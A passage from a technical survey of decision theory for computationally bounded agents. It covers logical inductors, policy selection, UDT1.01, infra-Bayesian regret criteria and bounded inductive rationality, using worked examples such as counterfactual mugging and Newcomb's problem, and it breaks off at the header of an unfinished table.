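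A Bayesian agent can always go back to its prior, because its present beliefs are that prior updated on evidence. The prices on day n, written Pₙ, come from trading rather than from updating a prior, and the earliest prices are largely arbitrary.

### Two obstacles

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains what goes wrong when an agent acts on these prices. One obstacle is that the agent never sees the results of actions it doesn't take. Suppose that each day it can take $5 or $10, and it takes whichever has the higher expected payoff according to the prices. A trader with most of the market's money might bet that the agent would get nothing if it took the $10. The bet is void whenever the agent takes the $5, so the trader never loses money, the price stays wrong and the agent takes $5 every day.

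An agent can avoid this by occasionally acting at random, but the results of random actions are a poor guide to the results of deliberate ones. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent also gets a large reward for being predicted to take the $5, say $100 times the probability the predictor gives to this. The predictor uses the same prices as the agent and can't foresee its random actions, so when the agent takes the $10 at random, it gets $5 more and the prediction stays the same. The agent therefore learns to take the $10, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent ends up with about $10 a day instead of $105.

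The other obstacle is that an agent can't easily be updateless about something it has computed. Suppose the agent knows a secret bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and again chooses between $5 and $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets $100, provided that a very powerful predictor, who doesn't know the bit, expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1, which earns $57.50 on average. But an agent that looks at the bit first always takes the $10, because the $100 isn't on offer when the bit is 0, and by the time the agent sees a 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done on 0.

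Garrabrant thinks this happens all the time. Someone with nothing to hide may refuse to answer a question so that their silence gives nothing away when they do have a secret. A Bayesian could go back to its prior over the bit and choose a response to each value. Garrabrant knew of no way to do this with a logical inductor.

### Choosing a policy early

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) suggests going back to an early stage of the inductor instead of a prior. The agent proceeds as follows:

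1. It runs the inductor for f(n) days, where f(n) is much smaller than n. Demski suggests log n as an example.
2. It uses those early prices to choose a policy from a limited set of programs. Each program takes the later prices Pₙ as its input and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor up to day n and gives the prices to the program it chose.

If m = f(n), the agent chooses the program p that maximises

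Eₘ(U | policy = p),

the expected utility at the early prices, given that the agent's policy is p. Now and then it chooses a program at random instead, in a way that the early stage can't predict, so that it gathers evidence about all of them. The early prices may not yet cover statements about day n in particular. The expectation therefore concerns any problem for which the agent would choose its policy at stage m.

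With logarithms to base 2, an agent that will run its inductor for a million days chooses its policy on about day 20. It doesn't have to list a response to every possible set of prices, because "take the action that is best according to the later prices" is a complete policy. Demski assumes an inductor that can withstand traders with exponential running times, so that its early prices are reasonable for much later problems. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that an ordinary inductor provides this if one looks at its prices only on widely spaced days.

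This agent pays in the counterlogical mugging if the digit of pi is too hard for the early stage to work out. It also handles XOR blackmail sensibly. In this problem, there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent's house has termites, which would cost $10,000. An honest predictor sends a letter asking for $100 if either the house has termites or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Agents that pay lose $199 on average and agents that refuse lose $100, since paying does not change the chance of termites. The early stage compares the two policies before any letter arrives and chooses to refuse.

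### How early to choose

In a version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1,000. The predictor runs the inductor for 1,000 days and puts $1,000,000 in a second box if the prices then give at least a 95 per cent chance that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind. The agent can run the same inductor for a million days, so it can work out whether the second box is full.

An agent that acts on its final prices knows what is in the second box and takes both. The predictor has learned to expect this, so the second box is empty. An agent that chooses its policy on day 20 doesn't yet know the forecast, but the predictor can easily repeat the agent's 20-day calculation. The agent therefore treats its choice of policy as evidence about the forecast and leaves the small box. It can do slightly better by taking both boxes a little under 5 per cent of the time, which adds almost $50 on average and keeps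 the forecast above the threshold.

Suppose that the prices are still chaotic on day 2 and sensible by day 20. Then the outcome depends on when the agent chooses its policy:

| Day of the choice | State of the early prices | Policy chosen | Usual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mostly arbitrary | Could be anything | Unpredictable |
| 20 | Sensible, forecast unknown | Leave the small box | $1,000,000 |
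| 5,000 | Forecast already known | Take both | $1,000 |

The method gives no rule for choosing the middle row, which is why Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick". A slower-growing f lets the agent pay in muggings on easier digits, but it also makes the agent choose its policy while its beliefs are cruder.

In some problems, even the earliest choice may come too late. In one of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. Planting them leaves the agent somewhat worse off, but is better for it than never existing. The early stage chooses to plant flowers if it doesn't yet know that the agent exists. If the designers gave the agent that fact as an axiom, it knows from the start that the creator ran it, and has no reason to plant them.

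Commenters looked for a better way to time the choice. Richard Ngo suggested that the agent could use an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. With the figures above, it would use its day 4 prices to decide how to use those of day 20. Martín Soto replied that this adds protection against learning too much but relies more on a stage when the agent knows very little, and still leaves open how fast f should grow. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide about each immediately. Demski answered that the first prices are too poor for the agent to recognise a mugging.

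No choice of f seems to solve the following problem. An agent can stay put and get 5, or cross a bridge and get 10, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses only because it is acting at random, leaving it with 0. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0. It would then never choose to cross, so any crossing would be random and would lead to 0. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if "crossing leads to 0" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to 0 and never chooses to cross, although crossing on purpose would have been safe.

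An early enough stage won't have found the proof, but f has to keep growing, so the early stage eventually does. Demski hadn't checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano, another commenter, doubted that it works when a trader with most of the money strongly favours crossing.

Demski was also dissatisfied that policy selection gives the agent no way to reconsider its chosen program, though the program itself may use later discoveries. Near the end of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he writes that he would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to replace itself, and that policy selection seems unlikely to provide one.

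### Worlds in which decisions add up

Diffractor began the UDT1.01 sequence in March 2024 to adapt UDT to agents with limited computation. The name refers to UDT1, Dai's original version, which chooses one action at a time. Since no agent can do well in every world where predictors respond to whole policies, Diffractor looks for a smaller class of worlds where choosing one action at a time works well.

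The main candidate is the class of locally affine worlds. With two actions and two observations, let π(h′) be the probability that the agent takes action 1 in history h′. A world is locally affine if, for every history h,

P(the next observation after h is 1) = c(h) + Σ mₕ(h′) · π(h′), summed over all histories h′.

The number mₕ(h′) is the influence that the decision at h′ has on what follows h. It can be negative, but it must stay the same whatever the agent does elsewhere. Diffractor calls the absolute values of these numbers the influence measure of h. In the strong version of the definition, the right-hand side must be a valid probability for every possible policy, so the influence measure sums to at most 1, which is the limit on influence described earlier.

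A locally affine world is much easier to describe. The ten-step problem has 1,023 points at which the next observation is due, and each needs one constant and 2,046 influences. The full description takes about 2.1 million numbers, which a computer can store.

The additive form also makes choosing easier. To maximise a sum such as f₁(x) + f₂(y) + f₃(z), one can choose x, y and z separately. If expected utility is a sum with one term for each decision, an agent can find the best policy by optimising each decision separately.

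### A weekly game with a patron

In one game of this form, someone tosses a fair coin every week for ten weeks, and after each toss the agent can give away $100. Before the first week, a patron who can predict the agent decides whether to award it $10,000, but the agent doesn't find out until the game is over. Giving away the $100 after a particular sequence of t tosses raises the chance of the award by 1/4ᵗ. There are 2ᵗ such sequences, so the decisions in week t have a combined influence of 1/2ᵗ, and the total for the ten weeks is just under 1.

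The agent reaches any particular sequence of t tosses with probability 1/2ᵗ. A policy of giving there is therefore worth

10,000/4ᵗ − 100/2ᵗ

dollars, which is positive as long as 2ᵗ is below 100. The best policy is to give for the first six weeks and then stop. It is worth about $9,244 under the prior, compared with about $8,990 for giving every week and nothing for never giving. There are 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies here too, but the agent finds the best one with a single comparison each week.

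In this game, the agent outgrows its concern for the patron. Diffractor offers a rule of thumb for when this happens. If the stakes are similar, a decision mainly serves the start of time when its influence there exceeds the probability of reaching the situation in which the agent makes it. One way to require that an agent outgrow bad early commitments is the condition that, for every endless history h and every finite history b,

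(1/n) Σ m_b(hᵢ)/μ(hᵢ) tends to 0,

where hᵢ is the first i observations of h, μ is their probability, and the sum runs over the first n steps. If the patron's game went on forever, the ratio in week t would be 1/2ᵗ, so the average would tend to 0.

Now suppose the patron cares only about what the agent does after unbroken runs of tails, and giving in week t of such a run raises the chance of the award by 1/2ᵗ. The total influence is the same as before, but giving is now worth 9,900/2ᵗ, which is always positive. On average the agent gives only about once, because the run will probably end soon. But an agent that saw only tails would give forever, and the ratio would stay at 1. Diffractor accepts that this can happen in very improbable histories, and suggests that it may be enough for the condition to hold with probability 1.

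Like the limit on total influence, the condition also doesn't stop an agent from paying Omega forever in the single-coin repetition. Although the agent never defers to any one past event for long, it always has another to defer to.

### When decisions don't add up

Even in a locally affine world, expected utility may not be a simple sum. Diffractor shows this with the Surprise Game. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The chance that the monster is prepared equals the chance p that the agent fights. Both probabilities are affine, but the expected utility multiplies them:

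0.5 · (1 − p) + p · (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

The best p is 1/4, which gives 0.5625. The value of fighting a little more depends on how often the agent already fights, so it can't decide without some idea of its own policy.

Diffractor's remedy is for the agent to look for small improvements to its policy instead of the best policy overall. The agent estimates its policy, works out which action it would be better to take slightly more often, and takes that action. In the Surprise Game, it fights if it estimates its chance of fighting to be below 1/4 and takes the safe reward if the estimate is above 1/4. If its estimate is the proportion of past rounds in which it fought, starting from 0, it fights in round 1, round 6 and every fourth round after that, or 25 times in 100 rounds.

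A monster could easily learn that pattern and be ready every time. Diffractor therefore proposes taking the estimate from a logical inductor. Traders would profit from any pattern they could detect, so the price of "the agent will fight" should stay close to 1/4, and the agent won't know which side of 1/4 the price will be on. Only a monster with more computing power than the traders could then exploit the agent.

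The same method turns any smoothly varying problem into a locally affine one by treating effects near the agent's estimated policy as if they were the same everywhere. The agent may then settle for a bad policy because no small change improves it. Suppose the patron pays only if the agent would give away $100 every week, whatever the coin did, and that the game lasts 200 weeks. Always giving costs $20,000 and earns $10,000, so never giving would be better. But an agent that expects to give in all other cases thinks that refusing once would forfeit the $10,000 and save at most $50 on average. It therefore keeps giving every week, which confirms its estimate.

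In a ten-week game with the same patron, always giving is worth $9,000, but an agent that expects to refuse in its other decisions has no reason to give once. UDT1.1 chooses correctly in both games because it compares whole policies.

Diffractor hopes that such cases will be uncommon, because an agent with very many decisions to adjust can usually find some small change that helps. Neural networks provide some support for this, since training them by small improvements works well in practice. But critics of UDT worry about cases in which a patron or predictor insists on a perfect record, and the rarity of such cases would not help an agent that faces one.

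### Observations nobody planned for

A policy specifies an action for each history of observations, but the agent also learns things while working out what those actions should be. It might calculate, for example, that paying Omega is worth $4,950, or that its conduct in wartime affects the chance of war. The agent would have acted differently if these results had been different, so they work like observations. Diffractor calls them unplanned, and calls an observation plannable if the agent could prepare a response to it in advance.

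An agent that chooses a policy well will always have reacted to something it had no plan for. Adding entries such as "if I calculate that paying is worth $4,950, pay" to its table of responses does not prevent this, because the agent has to do more calculations to fill in the larger table, and those calculations produce further unplanned results.

Diffractor therefore aims for less than complete updatelessness. An agent that can think should do at least as well as one that committed in advance to a fixed response to each plannable observation, because otherwise it would have reason to wish it couldn't think.

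UDT1.01 is meant to achieve this. Diffractor says one can prove, under "concerningly strong" assumptions, that however algorithms are assigned to plannable situations, using UDT1.01 slightly more often in any one of those situations is at least as good, by the agent's own estimates, as using any other algorithm slightly more often there. The result covers only small changes, so it doesn't rule out the bad outcome in the 200-week game, where the agent could do better only by changing many decisions at once.

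### Why it can pay to think longer

Once an agent reacts to its own calculations, it has to decide when to stop calculating and act. Diffractor argues that a logical inductor will eventually rate waiting above acting at once. This is a more exact version of the argument given earlier for relying on late beliefs. Let F(A) be the value that the agent will later assign to action A. The highest of these values is at least F(A) for every A, so

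E[max F(A)] ≥ max E[F(A)].

In the long run, an inductor's present estimate of A agrees with E[F(A)], the value it expects its later estimate to have. Suppose one action is certain to be worth 6 and another is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. If the agent chooses now, its best choice is the first action, which gets it 6. If it can first find out what the second action is worth, it gets 10 half the time and 6 otherwise, for an average of 8.

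The assumption about commitment that Diffractor finds dubious is, in the same notation,

E(U | commit to A now) ≤ E[F(A) | wait].

In Chicken, suppose Alice's opponent can see any commitment she makes now but can't predict what she will decide later. If she commits to daring, he swerves and she gets 0. If she waits, she will have more information when she chooses, but he will dare. She will then value daring at −10 and swerve, getting −1 instead of 0.

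The assumption also fails in the counterfactual mugging if the later self is updateful, because after the coin lands tails that self will see only a loss in paying. The argument for thinking longer therefore supports waiting only if the later self still takes into account how its action affects other branches, which ordinary updating doesn't do. In UDT1.01 the later self does this, following the rules already described for which beliefs to use.

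### Beliefs about very many situations

A long game still contains far too many histories for an agent to consider one by one. With two possible observations at each of 50 steps, there are over 2 quadrillion. Diffractor has the agent estimate only how much each later decision affects its present expected utility, without tracing the effect through every other situation. For example, someone may have learned that never revealing secrets is generally beneficial, without knowing in which situations this helps or by how much. In the ten-step problem, the agent needs a few thousand numbers with this method instead of about 2.1 million.

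The count still doubles with every step. Grouping similar situations could reduce it much further, but Diffractor knows no principled way to group them. Another idea is to let a logical inductor hold implicit beliefs. The agent could then get a sensible estimate from the inductor for any one of an enormous number of possibilities, without the inductor having kept a price for each. Diffractor considers this a critical step, though it wasn't enough to make UDT1.01 run on a logical inductor.

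### UDT1.01 and the four tests

Diffractor planned ten posts and promised the full algorithm in the eighth. In December 2025, the sequence's page listed only the first five, so the algorithm had not appeared there. Those five cover the history of UDT and the computation it requires, local affineness and influence measures, plannable and unplanned observations, when to defer to an earlier self, and implicit beliefs.

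UDT1.01 therefore doesn't yet define all its terms. Its definitions of local affineness and influence are exact, and anyone can check them against an example such as the patron's game. But the algorithm also needs estimates of how each decision affects other situations. These are the logical counterfactuals that earlier versions of UDT left undefined. Diffractor intended to get them from a logical inductor, but couldn't make it work with the algorithm.

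Diffractor's proposal gives clear answers in some repeated problems. If the agent knows the influences, it pays Omega every week, whether a new coin is flipped each time or a single flip is used forever. The problem is harder when a digit of pi replaces the coin. Diffractor thinks there is no fact about what the agent would have believed if pi had been different, so the agent relies on its latest self that didn't yet know the digit, could commit to a response, and had some opinion about what the commitment would achieve. An agent that worked out the digit years before it first heard of Omega may never have had such a self, and the published rules don't make clear what it should do.

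Strongly locally affine worlds exist, since the patron's game is one. It is less clear whether any agent satisfies the assumptions behind the result about small changes. The agent's beliefs about its own policy must be accurate even though it acts on those beliefs. A logical inductor can probably meet this requirement in the Surprise Game, but nobody has shown that one can meet all the others.

UDT1.01 comes closest to not recommending its own replacement, a test Diffractor had in mind from the start. The agent's later selves consider what its earlier selves would have wanted, so the earlier selves have less reason to bind them. But in the 200-week game, an agent that could commit to a whole new policy would gain $10,000 by committing never to give. The agent keeps its algorithm only because it considers one small change at a time.

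## Regret guarantees for agents that decide repeatedly

Most of UDT's trouble so far has come from priors that are wrong, incomplete or too large to compute with. Learning theory offers a different standard. It asks for an agent that does nearly as well in the long run as the best policy in some class, whichever of many possible worlds it is in. Theorists call the shortfall regret. If U_T(π) is what policy π would have earned over the first T rounds, then

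R(T) = max U_T(π) − U_T(agent), with the maximum taken over all policies π in the class.

An agent has low regret if R(T)/T tends to zero.

In the mugging with a fresh coin each week, suppose the agent is compared only with "always pay" and "always refuse". An agent that refuses for 20 weeks while it studies Omega, and pays from then on, forgoes about 20 × 4,950 = $99,000. That loss never grows, so its weekly average tends to zero. An agent that refuses forever forgoes an average of $4,950 a week, so it has high regret. In the single-coin repetition after tails, an agent that pays has high regret because refusing would have saved it $100 every week. Regret counts only earnings in the actual world, so it excludes what the agent would have received after heads.

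### Traps

No agent can have low regret in every world, because some mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent earns $50 a day in a room with one door, which locks behind anyone who goes through it. On the other side the agent will earn either $100 a day forever or nothing forever, and nothing in the room indicates which. Let q be the probability that the agent ever goes through. Its long-run average regret is

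good far side: $50 × (1 − q) a day;

bad far side: $50 × q a day.

The two amounts add up to $50, so the agent's regret is $25 a day or more in at least one of these worlds. A Bayesian agent goes through the door if it thinks the other side is more likely to be good than bad. That is sensible, but it depends entirely on the prior, and experience can correct the prior only after the door has locked.

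Vanessa Kosoy described a similar difficulty with UDT in a December 2025 comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, where she wrote that an agent can't be perfectly updateless and also learn. An agent that is careful about traps has to rely on its prior, so it will miss some opportunities that it could have discovered only by trying. She proposes that the agent be "priorist" (her word for updateless) about physics but learn about logic. This makes sense because an agent can usually run another computation after a disappointing result, whereas a physical experiment may leave it unable to try again.

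### Hypotheses that are sets of distributions

Bayesian learning works best when one of the agent's hypotheses is true. An agent with limited computing power can rarely count on this, since the world is more complex than the agent and may contain the agent itself. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel (the researcher who writes as Diffractor), allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions. As Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, the agent maximises its lowest expected utility over the set, as if an adversary were choosing the distribution:

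V(π) = min E_μ(U | π), with the minimum taken over all distributions μ in the set.

For example, a hypothesis might be that each toss of a coin has between a 40 and a 60 per cent chance of landing heads, with no further claim about the pattern. A bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $6 on tails is worth at least 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 6 = $0.40 on average, so the agent accepts it without needing to know how the chance varies within the range.

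The definition of regret changes accordingly. Let v be the most that any policy can guarantee per round under a hypothesis. Whenever that hypothesis is true of the agent's world, the agent should earn an average of nearly v or more per round. Kosoy thinks this is possible as long as there are no traps. If there are finitely many hypotheses and the game is divided into separate episodes, the agent can learn which hypothesis to follow by using a standard algorithm for choosing between slot machines, with each hypothesis treated as a machine.

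*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025, first author Appel) extends a general theory of regret bounds to hypotheses of this kind, though the new bounds are somewhat looser than the original ones. In one class the paper covers, each hypothesis recommends a single action in each state. It puts a lower limit on what that action will bring, counting both the immediate reward and a value for the next state, and makes no prediction about other actions. An agent could hold such a hypothesis about a world far too complicated for it to model fully.

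### Newcomb's problem and the mugging

In an interview on the same podcast, AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes", naming Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. Worst-case evaluation alone doesn't solve them all. Suppose the set contains one world where Newcomb's second box holds $1,000,000 and another where it is empty. If it is empty, taking only that box yields nothing and taking both yields $1,000, so an agent that judges each action by its worst case takes both.

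The solution is to include the agent's own behaviour in each hypothesis. In one world, Omega has predicted that the agent will take only the second box, and it does. In the other, Omega has predicted that the agent will take both boxes, and it does. When the agent evaluates a policy, it counts any course of events that contradicts the policy as the best possible result, here $1,001,000. An adversary therefore gains nothing by choosing a world in which Omega has mispredicted the agent. The worst case is $1,000,000 for taking only the second box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes only the second box.

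The same method works for a single counterfactual mugging, where the best possible result is $10,000. The set contains the probabilities for an agent that pays and those for an agent that refuses.

| Policy | Value if the world treats the agent as a payer | Value if the world treats the agent as a refuser | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | $4,950 | $5,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse after tails | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

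The $5,000 in the first row is the average of two equally likely results. After heads, Omega gives the agent nothing. After tails, the agent refuses under the hypothesis, which contradicts the policy and so counts as $10,000. The agent pays, and each policy's worst case equals its expected value under the original prior. The method gets this result without conditioning on an action of probability zero, but it still requires someone to describe both worlds.

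*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a test of such an agent in Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. If the agent leaves the small box with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α expects it to do so with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

At α = 0.5 the prediction is no better than chance. With the amounts used above, leaving the small box is best once α exceeds 0.5005. The experimenters put only $1 in the small box, and the agent consistently chose the optimal policy as they varied the accuracy. They had given it full information about the rewards, so the experiment tests the decision rule, not whether the agent can learn the problem. It also doesn't distinguish the rule from evidential decision theory, because both leave the small box when the predictor is accurate enough, but a counterfactual mugging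 would.

### When the rule agrees with updateless choice

Kosoy later gave the rule a name, disambiguative decision theory, and compared it formally with its rivals in work she presented at a 2025 conference. Let L be the agent's loss, which is never negative, and let Θ be its set of distributions over whole courses of events, including its own actions. The rule chooses the policy π that minimises

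max E_θ(L · c_π), with the maximum taken over all θ in Θ,

where c_π is 1 if the agent's behaviour is consistent with π and 0 if it isn't.

Her standard of comparison is functional decision theory, UDT's close relative. She represents it as a function K that gives the distribution K(π) that would result from each policy. To translate a problem, she forms Θ from all the K(π) and their mixtures. Three conditions then determine how well the rule does:

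- A problem is formally causal if any two policies give the same probability to every course of events consistent with both. All the theories then agree, provided causal decision theory uses a suitable account of what causes what.
- A problem is pseudocausal if two policies have the same results whenever following one of them is certain to look like following the other. Results therefore can't depend on what the agent would do in a situation of probability zero.
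- A problem is stable if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy certain to look like π* is also optimal. Every pseudocausal problem is stable.

Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal but not formally causal, because the outcome "heads, and Omega pays" is consistent with both paying and refusing but is possible only for an agent whose policy is to pay. Kosoy's main theorem is that, for any stable problem, the rule agrees with functional decision theory once the problem repeats enough times.

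One of her examples shows why repetition can be necessary. Omega tosses a fair coin, shows the agent the result and offers three buttons. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to press A whichever way the coin lands. But an evidential or causal agent that thinks it would have been equally likely to press A, B or C after the other result expects only 4/3 dollars from A, so it presses C.

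In a single round, the new rule also presses C. If a hypothesis has the agent press A after heads and C after tails, "always A" earns nothing after heads, and after tails it contradicts the hypothesis, which counts as $4. The average is $2, less than the $3 from C. But over several rounds, a contradiction in any round makes the loss for the whole run zero. An adversary who uses the bad hypothesis k times avoids a contradiction with probability 1/2ᵏ, and then imposes a loss of $4k. The expected loss, $4k/2ᵏ, is never more than $2, so "always A" falls short of $4 a round by at most $2 in total. It guarantees an average of $3.80 over ten rounds, and beats C in any run of at least three rounds.

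The rule fails in Transparent Newcomb. Suppose the agent always takes both boxes when the large one is empty, so its policies differ only in what it does when that box is full. Finding the box empty and getting $1,000 is consistent with either policy, so both have a worst case of $1,000 and the agent is indifferent between them. Repetition doesn't help because the problem isn't stable. If Omega sometimes fills the box by mistake for agents who would take both, the problem becomes pseudocausal and the theorem applies. Kosoy thinks this condition is natural, since an agent that observes something it considered impossible should conclude that it has misunderstood the problem. That is reasonable for a learner, but the condition excludes a problem that earlier versions of UDT were meant to solve.

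Kosoy points out limits of her comparison. She uses functional decision theory as the standard, but says it is unclear how to define its logical counterfactuals rigorously. She has since suggested asking instead which theories leave an agent with a reason to commit itself in advance. Adding a constant to every loss can also change what the rule recommends. A variant avoids this, but it responds so abruptly to changes in probabilities that she thinks it is incompatible with learning. She believes, but does not claim to have proved, that the theorem still holds when the agent observes only part of what happened in earlier rounds.

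### Learning about mathematics

The no-regret criterion Kosoy has in mind belongs to a larger framework, which Kosoy now calls Formal Computational Realism. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel represent a hypothesis as a joint belief about the results of computations and the state of the physical universe. An operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe runs. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), the underlying view is that whether something exists depends on whether a particular computation runs anywhere in the universe.

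Her proposed agent has a training phase followed by a deployment phase. In training, a learning module sends programs to a simulator, which runs them and returns the results. These runs are thought experiments about possible plans. The learning module then writes a program for a controller, and in deployment this program determines what the agent does in the physical world. The agent has a class of hypotheses about computable mathematics and a prior about how the physical universe depends on the mathematics.

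The criterion requires the learning module's regret to stay below a bound ε(Θ, N) for every mathematical hypothesis Θ in the class. The bound must shrink to zero as the computing time N grows, but it may be larger for hypotheses that are more complex or take more computation to test. Regret must also be low conditional on the agent existing, so the agent can't meet the criterion by doing well only in universes that don't contain it.

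Two features depart from strict updatelessness. The agent ignores the side effects of its own computations, such as harm done merely by simulating something, because otherwise a thought experiment could be a trap. It also gets lenient treatment for choosing at random. The agent must randomise so that an adversary can't behave well only in the cases the agent tests. Kosoy defends both features as fair, arguing that we should judge an agent by its decisions and not by the thinking that led to them.

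She expects such an agent to refuse a counterlogical mugging that reuses the same digit forever, but to pay if Omega uses a new digit each time or changes it every so many rounds. That would remove much of the conflict between updateless choice and learning, but she has not proved that the criterion has this result. She leaves for further research the link to Eventual Learning and the exact conditions under which her agent's behaviour approaches an updateless agent's.

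If someone proves the link, the result will probably cover less than Eventual Learning does. A coin toss is a physical fact, and the agent is supposed to keep its prior about physical facts. On the natural reading, the agent stops paying for a reused digit of pi but keeps paying for a reused coin. Lizard World is also a hypothesis about the physical universe, so learning mathematics won't remove it. A modeller who wants to keep the lizards from influencing the agent has to use the physical prior to do it.

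The boundary between physics and logic may not be sharp either. Commenting on a related proposal, one participant cited the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that no clear line separates truths of meaning from truths of fact, but the participant wasn't sure this would matter in practice. It could matter here because Kosoy treats physical and mathematical information differently, and an agent that reads a digit of pi off a calculator screen gets both.

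### Learning without a prior or counterfactual rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) takes a different approach to learning with limited computation. Its agent faces a sequence of decision problems. In round t, it chooses one option from a finite set, estimates its reward, and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The theory does not define the rewards that the other options would have given.

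Leaving out payoffs that depend on the agent's own program is reasonable, because no deterministic agent can guarantee low regret when they are allowed. Suppose a safe option always pays 1/2, and another option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the safe option in a share s of the rounds earns s/2 on average. If we hold the payoffs in each round fixed, always taking the safe option would have earned an average of 1/2, and always taking the other would have earned s. The larger of these exceeds s/2 by at least 1/4, so the agent's average regret is at least 1/4 for every s.

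Random choice can remove this obstacle, but minimising regret may then be the wrong aim. In their version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent takes the first option. That option is worth 1/4 + p/2, and the second is always worth p/4 more. The agent's expected reward and regret are

reward: 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4;

regret: p²/4.

Always taking the first option earns 3/4 with a regret of 1/4, while always taking the second earns 1/4 with no regret. An agent that minimises regret therefore chooses the worst available reward. This happens because regret is calculated by comparing options while holding the agent's probabilities fixed, even though those probabilities determine the rewards. Minimising regret is sensible here only if U_T(π) includes how the predictor would have responded to π.

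The authors replace regret with a test of hypotheses. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and gives an estimate of the reward, which they call its promise. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It must follow the hypothesis's recommendation in a set of test rounds, and over those rounds the sum of (reward − promise) must fall without limit.

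The first condition alone is very weak, since an agent could satisfy it by estimating 0 and choosing badly, but the second prevents this. If some simple hypothesis reliably delivers 0.6, the agent can reject it only finitely often, so its estimate must eventually stay at 0.6 or above. By the first condition, its average reward must then be at least that high.

Estimates are necessary because comparing average rewards alone can favour a worse rule. Suppose the agent may pick any number from a list and receives that number as its reward. If it tests "take the largest" mainly on lists of small numbers, and a worse rule mainly on lists of large ones, the worse rule will have the better average. Estimates allow for this difference because a hypothesis can give a lower estimate when the numbers on the list are small.

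An auction produces an agent of this kind. Each hypothesis has an account and bids its promise, or its balance if that is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, deducts the bid from that account and adds the reward. Each hypothesis gets small allowances that add up to infinity over time, although the total paid out per round tends to zero. A hypothesis that keeps overpromising loses its money, but its allowance gives it further chances. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the auction works for any list of efficiently computable hypotheses and needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves. They also show that no agent can do this within the hypotheses' own time limit, because a hypothesis could then copy the agent's calculation, recommend something else with a promise of 1 and never be tested.

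### Digits of pi and games

If these agents can efficiently identify an option that is certain to give a reward of at least L_t whenever they take it, their average reward in the long run is at least the average of L_t. The same guarantee holds, with the mean reward in place of L_t, when the option's rewards are random and independent with a computable mean. It also holds when the rewards are fixed but look random, meaning that no method within the agents' computing power can pick out rounds with a different average.

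The last result covers bets on mathematics. Suppose that in round t the agent can take a stated amount x_t or a reward equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi. If the agent can't predict these digits better than chance, it learns to take the digit when x_t is below 1/2 and x_t when it is above 1/2. Ordinary Bayesian theory assumes that the agent knows all mathematical truths, so its only recommendation is to calculate the digit. However, a boundedly rational inductive agent need not bet sensibly in any particular round, and the theory of such agents gives no bound on how many rounds they need to learn.

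The paper proves a folk theorem for games. For any pattern of joint play that gives each player more than it could guarantee by a fixed choice, some pair of these agents will settle arbitrarily close to that pattern, even though each tries only to maximise its reward in the current round. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, defecting guarantees 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so cooperation is possible.

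The proof constructs two players designed to cooperate with each other, which they do in most rounds. Occasionally one player tests hypotheses that recommend defecting, and in exactly those rounds the other player defects too. The hypothesis "defect and get 3" therefore earns only 1 when tested, so the player can reject it. The theorem also allows outcomes in which both players cooperate in 55 per cent of rounds and the same player exploits the other in the remaining 45 per cent, for average rewards of 2.45 and 1.10. It shows that rational learning is compatible with cooperation, but it doesn't predict cooperation between agents that haven't been coordinated.

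### Scoring the act or scoring the policy

These results determine what such an agent learns in fresh-coin muggings, once we decide what counts as an option. We scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 by adding $100 to each payoff and dividing by $10,100. Paying after tails scores 0, breaking even scores about 0.01, and winning $10,000 scores 1.

Suppose first that the agent decides after seeing tails and scores only the act. Refusing always scores 0.01 and paying always scores 0. The first of the three results requires an average of at least 0.01 over these decisions, so the agent learns to refuse almost every time. A hypothesis that recommends paying and predicts a score of 0.5 loses its whole bid whenever it wins the auction. The agent receives the $10,000 prizes in weeks when it has no decision to make, so they never count in favour of paying.

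Now suppose that each week, before the toss, the agent chooses between the policies "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked", and scores the policy on the whole week. "Pay if asked" scores 1 after heads and 0 after tails, averaging 0.5. The result for random rewards then requires an average of at least 0.5, which the agent can reach only by choosing "pay if asked" almost every week.

| What the agent scores | Record of paying | Record of refusing | What it learns | Average weekly earnings |
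|---|---|---|---|---|
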